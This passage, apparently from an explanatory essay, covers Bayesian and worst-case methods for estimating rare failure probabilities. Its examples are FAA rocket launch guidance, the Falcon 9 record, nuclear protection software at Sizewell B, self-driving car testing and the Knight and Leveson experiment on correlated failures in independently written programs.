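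An operator can give each earlier flight a weight from 0 (not at all similar) to 1 (equivalent). Suppose 10 flights of very similar rockets, weighted 1, had 2 failures, and 20 flights of less similar ones, weighted 0.3, had 6. The weighted record is 3.8 failures in 16 flights, which gives a Beta(3.8, 12.2) prior with a mean of 24%. If the new rocket's first four flights succeed, the estimate falls to 3.8/20, or 19%. Derks discounts last year's audit in the same way. An auditor can count matching transactions, but the similarity of two rockets is largely a matter of judgement.

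The FAA lists three main things to compare:

- **Vehicle characteristics.** These include the type of propellant, the control system and how far earlier flights have proved the technology.
- **Approach to reliability.** Developers who "fail fast" and learn from crashes generally have more failures on early flights than those who try to remove weaknesses before launch.
- **Organisational processes.** Operators should consider the independence and authority of the safety staff, audits, training, staff turnover and safety culture, as well as the developer's experience with rockets of similar size and technology.

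Outsiders can rarely see how a company manages safety, so the FAA suggests using indirect evidence, such as what customers required in their contracts or how valuable the payloads were.

With this many criteria, an operator could choose a set of "similar" rockets that happens to have few failures. The FAA therefore wants a logical reason for each grouping and a check that it is statistically meaningful. For each group, the operator adds 0.5 to the number of failures and 0.5 to the number of successes, which gives a beta distribution, and then compares how much the groups' distributions overlap. The added 0.5s come from the Jeffreys prior, a standard vague prior that has the same weight as one extra flight.

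The FAA's example covers the first two flights of new rockets by new operators. It divides the flights into three groups by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was new.

| Group | Failures | Flights | Raw rate | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 14 | 71% | Beta(10.5, 4.5) |
| Medium | 4 | 27 | 15% | Beta(4.5, 23.5) |
| Low | 5 | 26 | 19% | Beta(5.5, 21.5) |
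| All | 19 | 67 | 28% | Beta(19.5, 48.5) |

The high group barely overlaps with the others. If failures were spread at random over the 67 flights, the chance of 10 or more in this group would be about 1 in 5,000. The difference would be convincing even if someone had tried several dozen groupings before finding it. The other two groups overlap so much that the FAA does not consider them distinct, and the medium group failed less often than the low one. Together they had 9 failures in 53 flights, or 17%.

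The FAA also proposes a check after each failure. The operator counts the flights since the previous failure and reconsiders the method if the number is below

1/(1.5 × predicted failure probability)

In the FAA's example, a rocket with a predicted failure probability of 8% fails on flights 10 and 40. The 30-flight gap is well above the threshold of 8.3, so the method doesn't need a review. But this check doesn't distinguish good predictions from bad ones very well. If the true failure probability is 8%, there is a 49% chance that the next failure comes within eight flights and triggers a review. If the true probability is 16%, the chance is 75%.

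Two other instructions push the estimate upward. It should not normally be lower than the rocket's own failure rate, although a Bayesian estimate for an unlucky rocket often would be. Operators can also use different figures at different launch sites. Suppose each of two stages is expected to account for half of all failures, give or take 10 percentage points. At Vandenberg in California, where the first stage exposes relatively many people to debris, the operator would assign it 60% of failures. At Cape Canaveral, where the second stage is the bigger concern, the first stage would get only 40%. These figures are inconsistent for the same rocket, but each is cautious for its own site.

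The guidance does not appear to be final yet. The FAA announced it in a notice, *Advisory Circular No. 450.131-1, Probability of Failure* (2025), which invited comments until 24 September 2025. The agency promised a final version, but none is known to have been published by early December 2026.

The rule may also change. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, a group of industry and government members set up by the FAA, calls for a complete rewrite of 450.131 in its *Recommendation Report* (2026). The committee complains that the text is ambiguous and that the FAA has applied it inconsistently. It points out that a booster that landed safely on nine engines instead of the planned ten would count as a failure under the present wording.

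The committee also wants the FAA to accept that repairs after a failure should often lower the estimated chance of failure. The FAA's draft treats such repairs as part of a rocket's normal development, and the old failure usually keeps its full weight unless the operator has enough evidence that the repair worked. The FAA's position is safer for the public because a repair can miss the real cause or introduce a new fault, as the testers at BT allowed for in their networks.

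### Do the 2005 groups still hold?

No one seems to have published a count of first flights up to 2026 that uses the FAA's 2005 definitions of experience. The results of several partial counts depend heavily on the definitions used.

In the draft's example, new operators as a whole failed on 28% of early flights, the same rate as the experienced developers in the 2005 guide. Only the high group, at 71%, resembles the guide's inexperienced group. The FAA doesn't state which operators are in the high group, but elsewhere in the draft it describes "brand new" developers as those with no previous experience and a new engine. Inexperience may therefore matter most when the engine is also new. The comparison is rough, because the 2005 group contained only operators that had never succeeded, and the draft gives no dates for its 67 flights.

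First flights may also have become more reliable. Seradata's *maiden flights are becoming more reliable* reports that half of the first flights of brand-new rockets since 1990 had failed, but only 3 of the 10 since 2000. The article appears to date from about 2013, before many of today's private launch companies had flown.

The estimate for experienced developers depends just as much on definitions. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, counted 15 failures in 151 first and second flights between 1980 and 2017, or 10%, compared with 28% in the 2005 guide. They classed a developer as experienced only if it had at least five earlier successes. They also counted a rocket as new if it had a new engine, a different upper stage or a different set of strap-on boosters, so their list includes more than 20 versions of the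 Delta rocket. A modified Delta is much less risky than a completely new design. An experienced company with a completely new rocket could therefore cite 10% when 28% would be more appropriate, which would cut its calculated risk by almost two-thirds.

### Why engineering analysis missed early failures

Cross, a NASA engineer, and Vesely, who had retired from the agency, collected data on these launches because new rockets had failed significantly more often in early flights than engineers predicted. Engineers usually make these predictions with a probabilistic risk assessment, which lists the ways components can fail and combines their probabilities. According to Cross and Vesely, the chance of failure on an average rocket's first flight can be ten times the estimate for the same rocket once it is mature.

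Failure estimates for new rockets typically describe a mature rocket, after testing and flight experience have removed many of its faults. They therefore leave out or underestimate design errors, poor quality control, installation mistakes and the effects of the flight environment. Engineers have also had little chance to test the whole rocket together, so faults that affect several parts at once can remain undetected until launch.

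The work began with NASA's Ares I-X test rocket and a working group of the FAA, the Air Force and NASA. Cross and Vesely recall that the launch history of earlier rockets seemed the best predictor for new ones. To adapt that history to a particular design, they calculated failure rates for each kind of part on first and second flights. Upper-stage engines, for example, failed 3 times in 148 uses, and nose cone separation failed 3 times in 149. For a hypothetical rocket with two stages, five liquid-fuel engines and two solid boosters, combining these rates gives a 13.4% chance of failure on the first flight. The calculation treats the parts' failures as independent, although Cross and Vesely name faults shared across the system as one reason early rockets fail.

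Their estimate then falls with each success, to 7.0% after one flight, 2.4% after five and 1.3% after ten. These figures closely match a beta prior with a mean of 13.4% and a weight of 1.1 imaginary flights, close to the weight Hong and Kim chose. Such a small weight implies that most new rockets have a low chance of failure and a few have a very high one. Under the same prior, a rocket that failed on its first flight would have about a 55% chance of failing on its second.

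Analysts apply expert judgement by giving parts "flight credit". If a part has flown successfully on other rockets, or if the company has tested it thoroughly, analysts can treat it as if it had already completed several flights on the new rocket. In the example, the solid boosters and upper-stage engines receive credit for five flights, while the new first-stage engines, nose cone and software receive none. This lowers the estimated chance of failure from 13.4% to 8.9%. A testing programme that found every hidden fault would earn credit for ten flights and lower the estimate to that of a mature rocket. Cross and Vesely do not compare the credit that analysts gave to real rockets with how those rockets performed.

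### A forecast for Falcon 9

One Bayesian forecast concerns a real rocket that has since flown many times. In 2015, a SpaceX Falcon 9 broke up on the 19th flight of its type, after 18 successes. SpaceX concluded that a steel strut inside a fuel system tank had probably snapped at about a fifth of the load it should have withstood. The same type of strut had worked on all earlier flights.

Everett and Dezfuli (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9*, used this record to ask when the rocket would be safe enough for astronauts. A beta prior for a fixed failure rate can't represent improvement, so they assumed that the chance of failure on flight T is

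α × T^(−β)

Here α is the chance of failure on the first flight and β measures how fast the rocket improves. They are not the parameters of a beta distribution. With β = 0.45, for example, each doubling of the number of flights cuts the chance of failure by 27%, while a negative β means that the rocket gets worse. Everett and Dezfuli gave α a flat prior from 0 to 1. Their prior for β ranged from −0.5 to 1, with a peak at 0.45. They based the peak on published experience with reliability programmes and on the records of the space shuttle (0.41) and the Atlas V and Delta IV rockets (both 0.50).

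The prior for β determined whether the forecast showed improvement or decline. Eighteen successes followed by a failure suggest that a rocket is getting worse, and the best fit to the flight data alone had a slightly negative β. With the prior included, Everett and Dezfuli attributed the late failure to bad luck and predicted that the chance of success would rise steadily, from 93.8% on the 20th flight to 95% on the 40th.

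NASA wanted the chance of losing a crew during ascent to be at most 1 in 1,000. If the escape system saves the crew in 85% of launch failures, the rocket must succeed 99.3% of the time. Everett and Dezfuli gave only a 6% chance that Falcon 9 would be that reliable by its 40th flight. Even if every launch from then on succeeded, their average estimate would not reach 99.3% until flight 129, and they considered such a run unlikely.

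Falcon 9 did achieve that unlikely run, completing more than 300 further flights before its next failure in flight, in July 2024. The first part was not very surprising, because the forecast implied only about one failure between flights 20 and 40. The full run was much more surprising. With a flat prior and a constant failure rate, 18 successes and one failure would give only a 0.4% chance of 300 successes in a row. Everett and Dezfuli's model would give a higher chance because it allows for improvement, but Falcon 9 still did far better than their central forecast.

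One rocket is too few to judge the method's calibration. SpaceX also introduced an upgraded version on flight 20 and made further major changes later, so the forecast and the flight record partly concern different versions of the rocket. Under the FAA's draft guidance, such an upgrade could reduce the weight given to the first 19 flights, including the failure.

The record also depends on what counts as a flight. In September 2016 a Falcon 9 exploded on the launch pad while crews were fuelling it for an engine test, destroying the satellite on top. Under the FAA's 2005 guide, a flight begins only at liftoff, so this loss would not appear in the rocket's flight history. Counting it would give two failures in about 30 attempts, or roughly 7%, close to what Everett and Dezfuli had predicted for that period.

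## Nuclear protection software that has passed every test

The software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency normally has to pass every test in a long series. Analysts must therefore estimate its failure probability from a record with no failures, whereas new rockets fail often enough for analysts to learn from the failures.

A reactor protection system monitors quantities such as temperature, pressure, coolant flow and neutron flux. If the readings indicate a problem such as a pump failure or a loss of coolant, the system must shut the reactor down and keep it safe. Engineers call each such occasion a demand, and they judge the system by its probability of failure on demand. A software fault causes a failure every time the same circumstances recur, but engineers are uncertain which circumstances those are and how often they will arise.

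### What a clean record can prove

An analyst who starts with a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), and runs n tests that all pass ends up with Beta(1, n + 1). Its mean is 1/(n + 2), or roughly 1/n, as in the flat-prior estimates for rockets. To be 99% sure that the failure probability is below a target, the analyst needs between four and five times as many tests as it takes to bring the mean below that target.

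| Target | Tests needed for the expected value | Tests needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 998 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,998 | about 46,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 billion | about 4.6 billion |

Testers can run enough tests to check the first target but not the last, because a billion tests at one a minute would take 1,900 years. Yet *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) cites a claimed failure probability of one in a billion for the combined control and instrumentation safety systems of the UK EPR, a British reactor design.

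A clean test record also gives limited assurance about future tests. Under a flat prior on the failure probability, software that has passed 5,000 tests has only about an even chance of passing all of the next 5,000.

The prior has so much influence because passed tests never add to α, the number of imaginary failures. The estimate after n passed tests is α/(α + β + n). An analyst who starts with a tenth of an imaginary failure instead of a whole one will get an estimate about ten times lower, however many tests the software passes. A few real failures would outweigh this difference.

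### Judgement and testing at Sizewell B

British engineers faced this problem in the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on England's east coast. According to a minister's description in Hansard (1989), a computer-based primary system would protect against all faults, and a secondary system without computers would protect against the more likely ones. According to a later answer in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to using the software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case.

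*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that the original target for the primary system was a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. The evidence included the quality of the development process, test results and static analysis, which examines code without running it. A review of the whole plant then showed that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the simpler secondary system could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the software on that basis, using qualitative evidence.

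Statistical testing came after the licence. The utility had a simulator that could generate realistic demands, and the plan was to run 5,000 of them without a failure. With a flat prior, that many passed tests give 99.3% confidence in a failure probability below 1 in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues report that the tests supported the claim with high confidence. The assessors at Sizewell B therefore used judgement and then testing, rather than combining them in a single calculation.

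Accounts differ on why the tests took place. Littlewood and Wright (1997), one of whom took part in the discussions, say in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that the utility volunteered the tests and that they were not part of the licensing process. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, describe them as part of a confidence-building programme that the regulator required.

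The calculation depends on the simulated demands being like real ones. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, point out that test inputs must occur in realistic proportions, as well as being ones the plant could produce. If the simulator never produced a kind of demand that makes up 1% of real demands, and the software failed on all of those, it could pass all 5,000 tests and still have a failure probability of 1%. Other conditions are easier to meet. The system resets after every shutdown, so one test shouldn't affect the next, and testers can easily spot a failure because every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown.

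If a test fails, engineers must fix the fault and test the software again. Littlewood and Wright show that treating the repaired software as new and requiring another 4,602 passes can be too lenient, because an early failure is evidence of poor work. Under their rule, one failure raises the total number of tests required to 6,635. Software that fails on the 1,000th test must therefore pass 5,635 more after the repair, while software that fails on the 4,602nd must pass 2,033 more. The rule ignores the chance that the repair introduces a worse fault, a possibility the testers at BT had included in their networks.

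The software's later record in operation can hardly confirm or refute the estimate. If a reactor has one real demand a year for 40 years, the chance of seeing no failures is 96% when the failure probability is 1 in 1,000 per demand, and still 67% when it is 1 in 100.

British practice still consists of an assessment of how the manufacturer developed the system, followed by independent checks by the plant's operator, which can include statistical tests (EDF Energy, 2024). Bishop and Povyakalo reported in 2020 that such tests were under way for new British nuclear power stations.

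### The worst prior that fits an expert's belief

Bishop and colleagues recall that some of the reasoning about Sizewell B seemed to be that, because experts were reasonably confident the failure probability was below 1 in 10,000, it must be safe to use 1 in 1,000 in calculations for the whole plant. They wanted to know when such an argument is valid, and their answer became known as conservative Bayesian inference.

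Experts can rarely describe a complete prior. An expert may be able to say only, "I am 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 2,000." Infinitely many priors fit this statement. In this method, the analyst uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer to the question being asked.

Call the bound y and the expert's doubt x, so that the expert has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y. Before any tests, the worst prior is easy to find. The favourable part of the probability, 1 − x, could lie anywhere from 0 to y, and the worst place for it is exactly at y. The doubt, x, could lie anywhere from y to 1, and the worst place for it is at 1, where the system fails on every demand. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

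(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With x = 0.01 and y = 0.0005, this is 0.010495, or just over 1%. Most of that comes from the expert's doubt, x, so tightening the bound, y, makes little difference. With 99% confidence, even a bound of 1 in 100,000 would still give about 1%. To support a figure of 1 in 1,000 in this way, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in a bound of 1 in 10,000. The reasoning at Sizewell B therefore fails if it rests only on ordinary levels of confidence.

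Passed tests greatly reduce the worst-case chance of failure. A single pass rules out a system that always fails, so the worst case no longer places the doubt at a failure probability of 1. After n passes, the worst case places it close to 1/n, provided the bound is much lower than that. A system with a higher failure probability would probably have failed a test already, and one with a lower failure probability would fail less often in future. In this example, the worst place for the doubt after 50 passes is about 2%. The table gives the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand for a bound of 0.0005.

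| Passed tests | 90% confident in the bound | 95% confident | 99% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.013 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.0023 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00088 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00052 | 0.00050 |

If an expert is 99% confident, 50 passed tests are enough to bring the figure down to 0.00057. With a flat prior, it would take more than 1,700. The "worst-case" prior requires fewer tests here because the expert's statement already provides most of the evidence that the software is reliable.

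The same calculation applies to the numbers from Sizewell B. If an expert had been only 50% confident that the software met the original target of 1 in 10,000, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand after 5,000 passed tests would be 0.00016. With 10% confidence, it would be 0.00032. Both are well below 1 in 1,000, so the experts' disagreement would hardly have mattered after the tests.

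However, no number of passed tests can bring the figure below y, because the worst prior puts no probability below y. The worst prior also changes with the question, so an analyst who wants the chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands has to find a new one and can't reuse the figure for one demand.

### Software that might be perfect

One way to get below the bound is to allow for a chance that the software is perfect, meaning it will never fail however long it runs. This can be easier to defend than a tiny failure probability, although it sounds like a stronger claim. Bishop and colleagues argue that an expert might believe a simple, carefully verified program has a chance of being completely right, but that it is hard to see what evidence would support a failure probability of exactly one in a billion.

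If the expert is still 99% confident in a bound of 0.0005 but now gives the software a 50% chance of being perfect, the worst-case chance of failure after 1,000 passed tests is 0.00019, compared with 0.00050 before. With a 90% chance of perfection, it is 0.00003.

A probability of perfection also applies to any length of service. A system with a 99% chance of being perfect has at least a 99% chance of surviving any number of demands. A system that can fail needs a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 per demand to have a 99% chance of surviving 100 demands, and about 1 in a million to have the same chance of surviving 10,000.

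The idea is especially useful when a plant has two protection systems and either can shut down the reactor. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* traces it to discussions with engineers who were licensing such a pair, with a required failure probability of one in a million. Engineers can't multiply the two systems' failure probabilities, because both may fail on the same difficult demands. But Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed that if the second system is so simple that it may be perfect, the chance that both fail is at most the first system's failure probability times the chance that the second is imperfect. If these are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the pair meets the target of one in a million. The result makes the worst-case assumption that an imperfect second system fails whenever the first one does.

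Someone must still supply the probability of perfection, and passed tests raise it surprisingly little. In one example from the 2015 paper by Zhao and colleagues, an expert gives a 90% chance of perfection, a 5% chance of a failure probability above 1 in 1,000 and a 5% chance of something in between. The worst prior that fits these figures puts the in-between 5% at a failure probability just above zero, where no test can distinguish the software from perfect software. After 10,000 passed tests the probability of perfection is 94.7%, and further tests can't raise it.

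Zhao and colleagues consider this too conservative to be useful, so they exclude priors they think no reasonable expert would hold, such as one with a lump of probability at a single non-zero value. If the non-zero part must follow a beta distribution with α and β of at least 1, 10,000 passed tests raise the probability of perfection to 99.3%. But this improvement depends on the assumed shape of the prior, which gives imperfect software only a 0.07% chance of a failure probability below one in a million. That almost rules out the troublesome case before any testing.

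### A developer's earlier systems

A developer may argue that its earlier systems have never failed, so the new one is probably sound too. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) turns this argument into a hierarchical model in which the development process produces a perfect system with unknown probability θ, and the earlier systems provide evidence about θ.

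In their simplest version, every imperfect system has a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. The expert is 95% sure that θ is at least 0.9 and 90% sure that it is at least 0.99. Under the worst prior that fits these two statements, the 5% doubt about the first bound changes as follows:

| Earlier systems without a failure | Demands on each | Doubt that θ is at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5% |
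| 10 | 10,000 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% |

Testing more systems helps to estimate θ, the probability that the process produces a perfect system. Running more demands on each system doesn't help, because 10,000 demands already reveal almost every imperfect system. A process with θ = 0.9 would produce ten perfect systems in a row 35% of the time, but 50 in a row only 0.5% of the time. But few developers of nuclear protection software have built 50 similar systems.

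The results are less encouraging when imperfect systems can have any failure probability. If the expert gives only one bound for θ and one for the chance that an imperfect system passes all its tests, a good record can increase the doubt. In one example, ten successful systems raise it from 5% to 5.7%. This happens because the worst prior includes a process that makes many very reliable but imperfect systems, and such a process would be expected to produce a flawless record. If the expert gives more detailed beliefs, 50 successful systems can again reduce the doubt to 0.05%, but with other plausible-looking numbers, ten systems raise it to 8.3%.

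Zhao and colleagues suggest that a plant's operator and its regulator negotiate over these detailed beliefs instead of the final claim. They would need to agree on seven numbers. That makes the argument open to inspection, but three of the numbers concern the chance that the process produces an imperfect system that passes every test, which is hard to judge from experience.

### A replacement believed to be better

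When a plant replaces software with a version that engineers believe is better, the old version's failure distribution can be an optimistic prior for the new one, even if the new version is certainly no worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) show this in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*.

A small invented example shows why. Suppose the old software has a 90% chance of a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance of 1 in 10. The new software is the same in the good case, but in the bad case its failure probability is only 1 in 1,000. It is never worse and may be much better. If the new software passes 1,000 tests, an analyst who used the old distribution as the prior would rule out the bad case, since software that fails one time in 10 would almost certainly not pass them all, and would estimate a failure probability of 1 in 100,000. But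 the improvement has also made the fault harder to detect, because software that fails one time in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing every test. With the correct prior, the estimate is about 5 in 100,000, five times as high.

Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which the old system's probability of failure has a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution, with a mean of about 1 in 1,000. If the replacement passes 10,000 tests, using this distribution as the prior gives an estimated failure probability of 0.000083. If the engineers are certain that the replacement is no worse than the old system, the worst-case estimate after those tests is 0.000138. If they are only 90% sure, the worst case is 0.000237, and no amount of testing can bring it below 0.000086.

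### Failure probabilities from the development process

Other nuclear researchers estimate failure probabilities from the way a team developed the software, using networks like those Fenton and Neil built for consumer electronics. One such method is BAHAMAS, from Idaho National Laboratory. *Redundancy guided System theoretic Hazard* (2024) describes it as a way to analyse new software with little or no operating history.

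Idaho National Laboratory's *BAHAMAS Calculation* sets out the steps. The method divides development into six stages and assumes that every fault starts as a human error in one of them. Analysts estimate the chance of an error at each stage with methods that safety engineers already use for human operators. They then multiply it by the chance that an error leaves a particular type of fault after review, which is

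G × e^(−4 × T × R)

where G is the general expected probability of that type of fault at that stage, T is the "trigger coverage" of the reviews, and R is the average number of reviews per task. The network combines the six stages to get the chance that each type of fault remains in the finished software, and then adds up the contributions of all the types to a particular kind of failure.

Suppose the chance of a human error is 10% at every stage, G is 0.2 and T is 0.5. With one review per task, the chance that this type of fault remains is 0.27% per stage and 1.6% across all six stages. A second review cuts the total to 0.22%. In the formula, every extra review reduces the chance by the same proportion, but reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors, as the spreadsheet experiments showed.

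Conservative Bayesian inference combines test results with only a few beliefs, whereas BAHAMAS relies on many detailed estimates and uses no test results. BAHAMAS is cautious in assuming that any remaining fault is active, since in practice a fault might cause a failure on only one demand in 10,000. But its inputs are single best estimates, so the result is not guaranteed to be cautious overall.

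There is little evidence that BAHAMAS works. *A novel approach for software reliability analysis* reports that BAHAMAS estimates agreed with other estimates in a case study of a digital reactor trip system. This is much weaker evidence than agreement with observed failures, and no known study compares BAHAMAS forecasts with failures in service.

### Self-driving cars and the Waymo forecasts

Developers of self-driving cars also want to demonstrate that very rare events are rare enough. In the United States in 2013, human drivers were involved in about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. The RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe.

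Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied conservative Bayesian inference to the same question in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. The required test distance falls to 69 million miles if experts are 90% confident before road testing that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because a simple backup system can always stop the car. It rises to 476 million miles if the experts are only 10% confident.

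The worst prior for this question puts the doubt just above the human fatality rate. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by only 2.1 if the experts start with 90% confidence (9 to 1), but by 171 if they start with 10% (1 to 9). The difference of over 400 million miles comes entirely from the experts' prior beliefs, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to justify such strong beliefs.

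Zhao and colleagues also compared forecasts with later events, using a different kind of model. California requires companies to report disengagements, which are occasions when a human driver takes over from the car. The researchers used 51 months of reports from Waymo, Google's former self-driving car project, covering 528 disengagements. They ran eight software reliability growth models, which assume that a system changes as engineers fix its faults. For each disengagement, they used the models to predict how far the cars would drive before the next one.

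Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Zhao and colleagues then recalibrated them, using the errors in past predictions to correct new ones. This greatly reduced the bias of most models and brought their forecasts closer together, at about 7,000 to 8,000 miles between disengagements by the end of the period.

Waymo reported only monthly totals, so the researchers had to place the disengagements at random within each month. Disengagements are also a poor measure of safety, and a model that has predicted well so far can still miss a sudden change after the latest software update. The results therefore support recalibration as a planning tool, but they don't test conservative Bayesian inference or its forecasts of fatalities.

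### Are worst-case priors too pessimistic?

A deliberately pessimistic prior may lead people to reject good software. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how many more tests such a prior can require. With a flat prior, 4,602 passed tests are enough for a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to three ranges of failure probability, and used the worst prior that fits them. This raised the number of tests required to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they drew the line between the upper two ranges.

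The increase is so large because a flat prior gives almost no probability to very low failure rates. When the analyst keeps only the three facts, nearly all the probability can move to wherever it makes the result worst. An expert with real confidence in the software would give the analyst better facts to start from, and the increase would be much smaller.

If the expert's beliefs are too vague, a single failure reduces the worst-case chance of surviving future demands to zero, however many tests the software has passed. Salako and Muhammad argue that this result isn't "too" conservative, because it correctly reflects that the expert hasn't given any reason to rule out the worst explanation.

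They are right about the logic, but a regulator may still need more than a worst case. If the worst-case figure meets the target, the regulator can accept the software without arguing about the rest of the prior. If it doesn't, the regulator can't tell from the figure whether the software is bad or the evidence is thin. The figure also isn't a guarantee, because the calculation assumes independent tests. Small departures from that assumption can matter a great deal, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to deal with them.

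Worst-case figures are most misleading when a manager has to choose between two systems. Suppose an old system has an expected failure probability of 1 in 1,000, and engineers are 90% sure that an untested replacement is no worse. The worst-case prior assigns the other 10% to the replacement always failing. This makes its worst-case failure probability about 1 in 10, so a manager who compared the two numbers would keep the old system. In the example from Littlewood and colleagues, 1,000 passed tests are enough to reverse that choice, because they lower the replacement's worst-case figure to 0.00065, below the old system's expected 0.001.

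## The 27-version experiment and the assumption of independent errors

Separately written programs, like a nuclear plant's two protection systems, can fail on the same inputs. The best-known evidence comes from research on N-version programming, in which several people separately write programs for the same task and the system uses the majority answer. If each program fails on 1 input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, any two will both fail on only 1 input in a million.

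Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

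The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They compared each program's 241 outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests in an earlier project. They counted any difference as a failure.

Six programs never failed. The others failed between 2 and 9,656 times, with a median of 264. The average failure rate across all the programs was 0.07%. The students had been too pessimistic, unlike most experts in the earlier cases. More than half of the 21 who estimated their program's reliability put it at 95% or less, but even the worst program was right on 99% of the inputs.

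### 1,255 shared failures instead of 127

If the failures are independent and program i fails with probability p_i, the chance that no program fails on a given input is the product of all the terms (1 − p_i). The chance that two or more programs fail is 1 minus this product, minus the chance that exactly one fails. With the observed failure rates, this predicts 127 such inputs in the million, a figure also given in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), but there were actually 1,255.

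Of the million inputs, 551 made exactly two programs fail, 343 made three fail, 242 made four fail, and 119 made between five and eight fail. If the programs had failed independently, fewer than one input would be expected to make three or more fail, but 704 did.

Knight and Leveson tested independence by dividing the gap between the actual and expected numbers by the standard deviation under independence, which is about 11. The result was 100.5, and anything above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

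Some pairs of programs failed on many of the same inputs. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, some students, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be 0 degrees but forgot 180. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. But programs with the same fault don't always fail on the same inputs. Four programs wrongly compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail.

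Majority voting still helped a lot. A group of three programs gave a wrong majority on about 40 inputs per million on average, compared with about 700 failures per million for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the figure for a group of three would have been about 1 per million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

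### The critics and the reply

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students at UCLA. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results.

The critics said UCLA's own experiments had produced different results. One had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults that programmers removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that UCLA had counted identical faults and never tested whether failures were independent. Even different faults can make programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, later ran the same kind of test on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

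The critics also blamed casual programming and too little testing. But the average failure rate in one UCLA experiment was 27%, compared with 0.07% in the 27-version experiment, although the UCLA researchers may have chosen unusually difficult inputs. In another study, Leveson and a colleague found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind shared failures. Knight and Leveson suggest that people who design tests may overlook the same things as people who write programs.

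Another complaint was that the experiment's six-page specification left little room for programs to differ, whereas UCLA's was 64 pages long. Knight and Leveson pointed out that UCLA's specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which made the programs more alike.

The use of students is a fairer criticism, but it applies to the UCLA experiments too. A participant with more than ten years of professional experience and a student with none wrote programs that failed on some of the same inputs. Knight and Leveson tested only one problem, with programs of a few hundred lines, and never claimed that their result held for all software. They concluded that engineers should not assume independence without evidence.

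### Why separate programmers fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written by people who never communicate can still fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others.

Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. This measures how difficult the input is. For a random programmer and a random input, the chance of failure is the average of θ(x), which we can call p. Now choose a second programmer separately. On a given input, the two programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs,

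P(both fail) = average of θ(x)²

The variance of θ is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

P(both fail) = p² + variance of θ

A variance can't be negative, so the average chance of joint failure is never below p². It equals p² only if practically all inputs are equally difficult.

Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with 1% of programs failing on each, and 10% are difficult, with 21% failing.

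| | Easy inputs | Difficult inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| One program fails | 1% | 21% | 3% |
| Two programs both fail | 0.01% | 4.41% | 0.45% |

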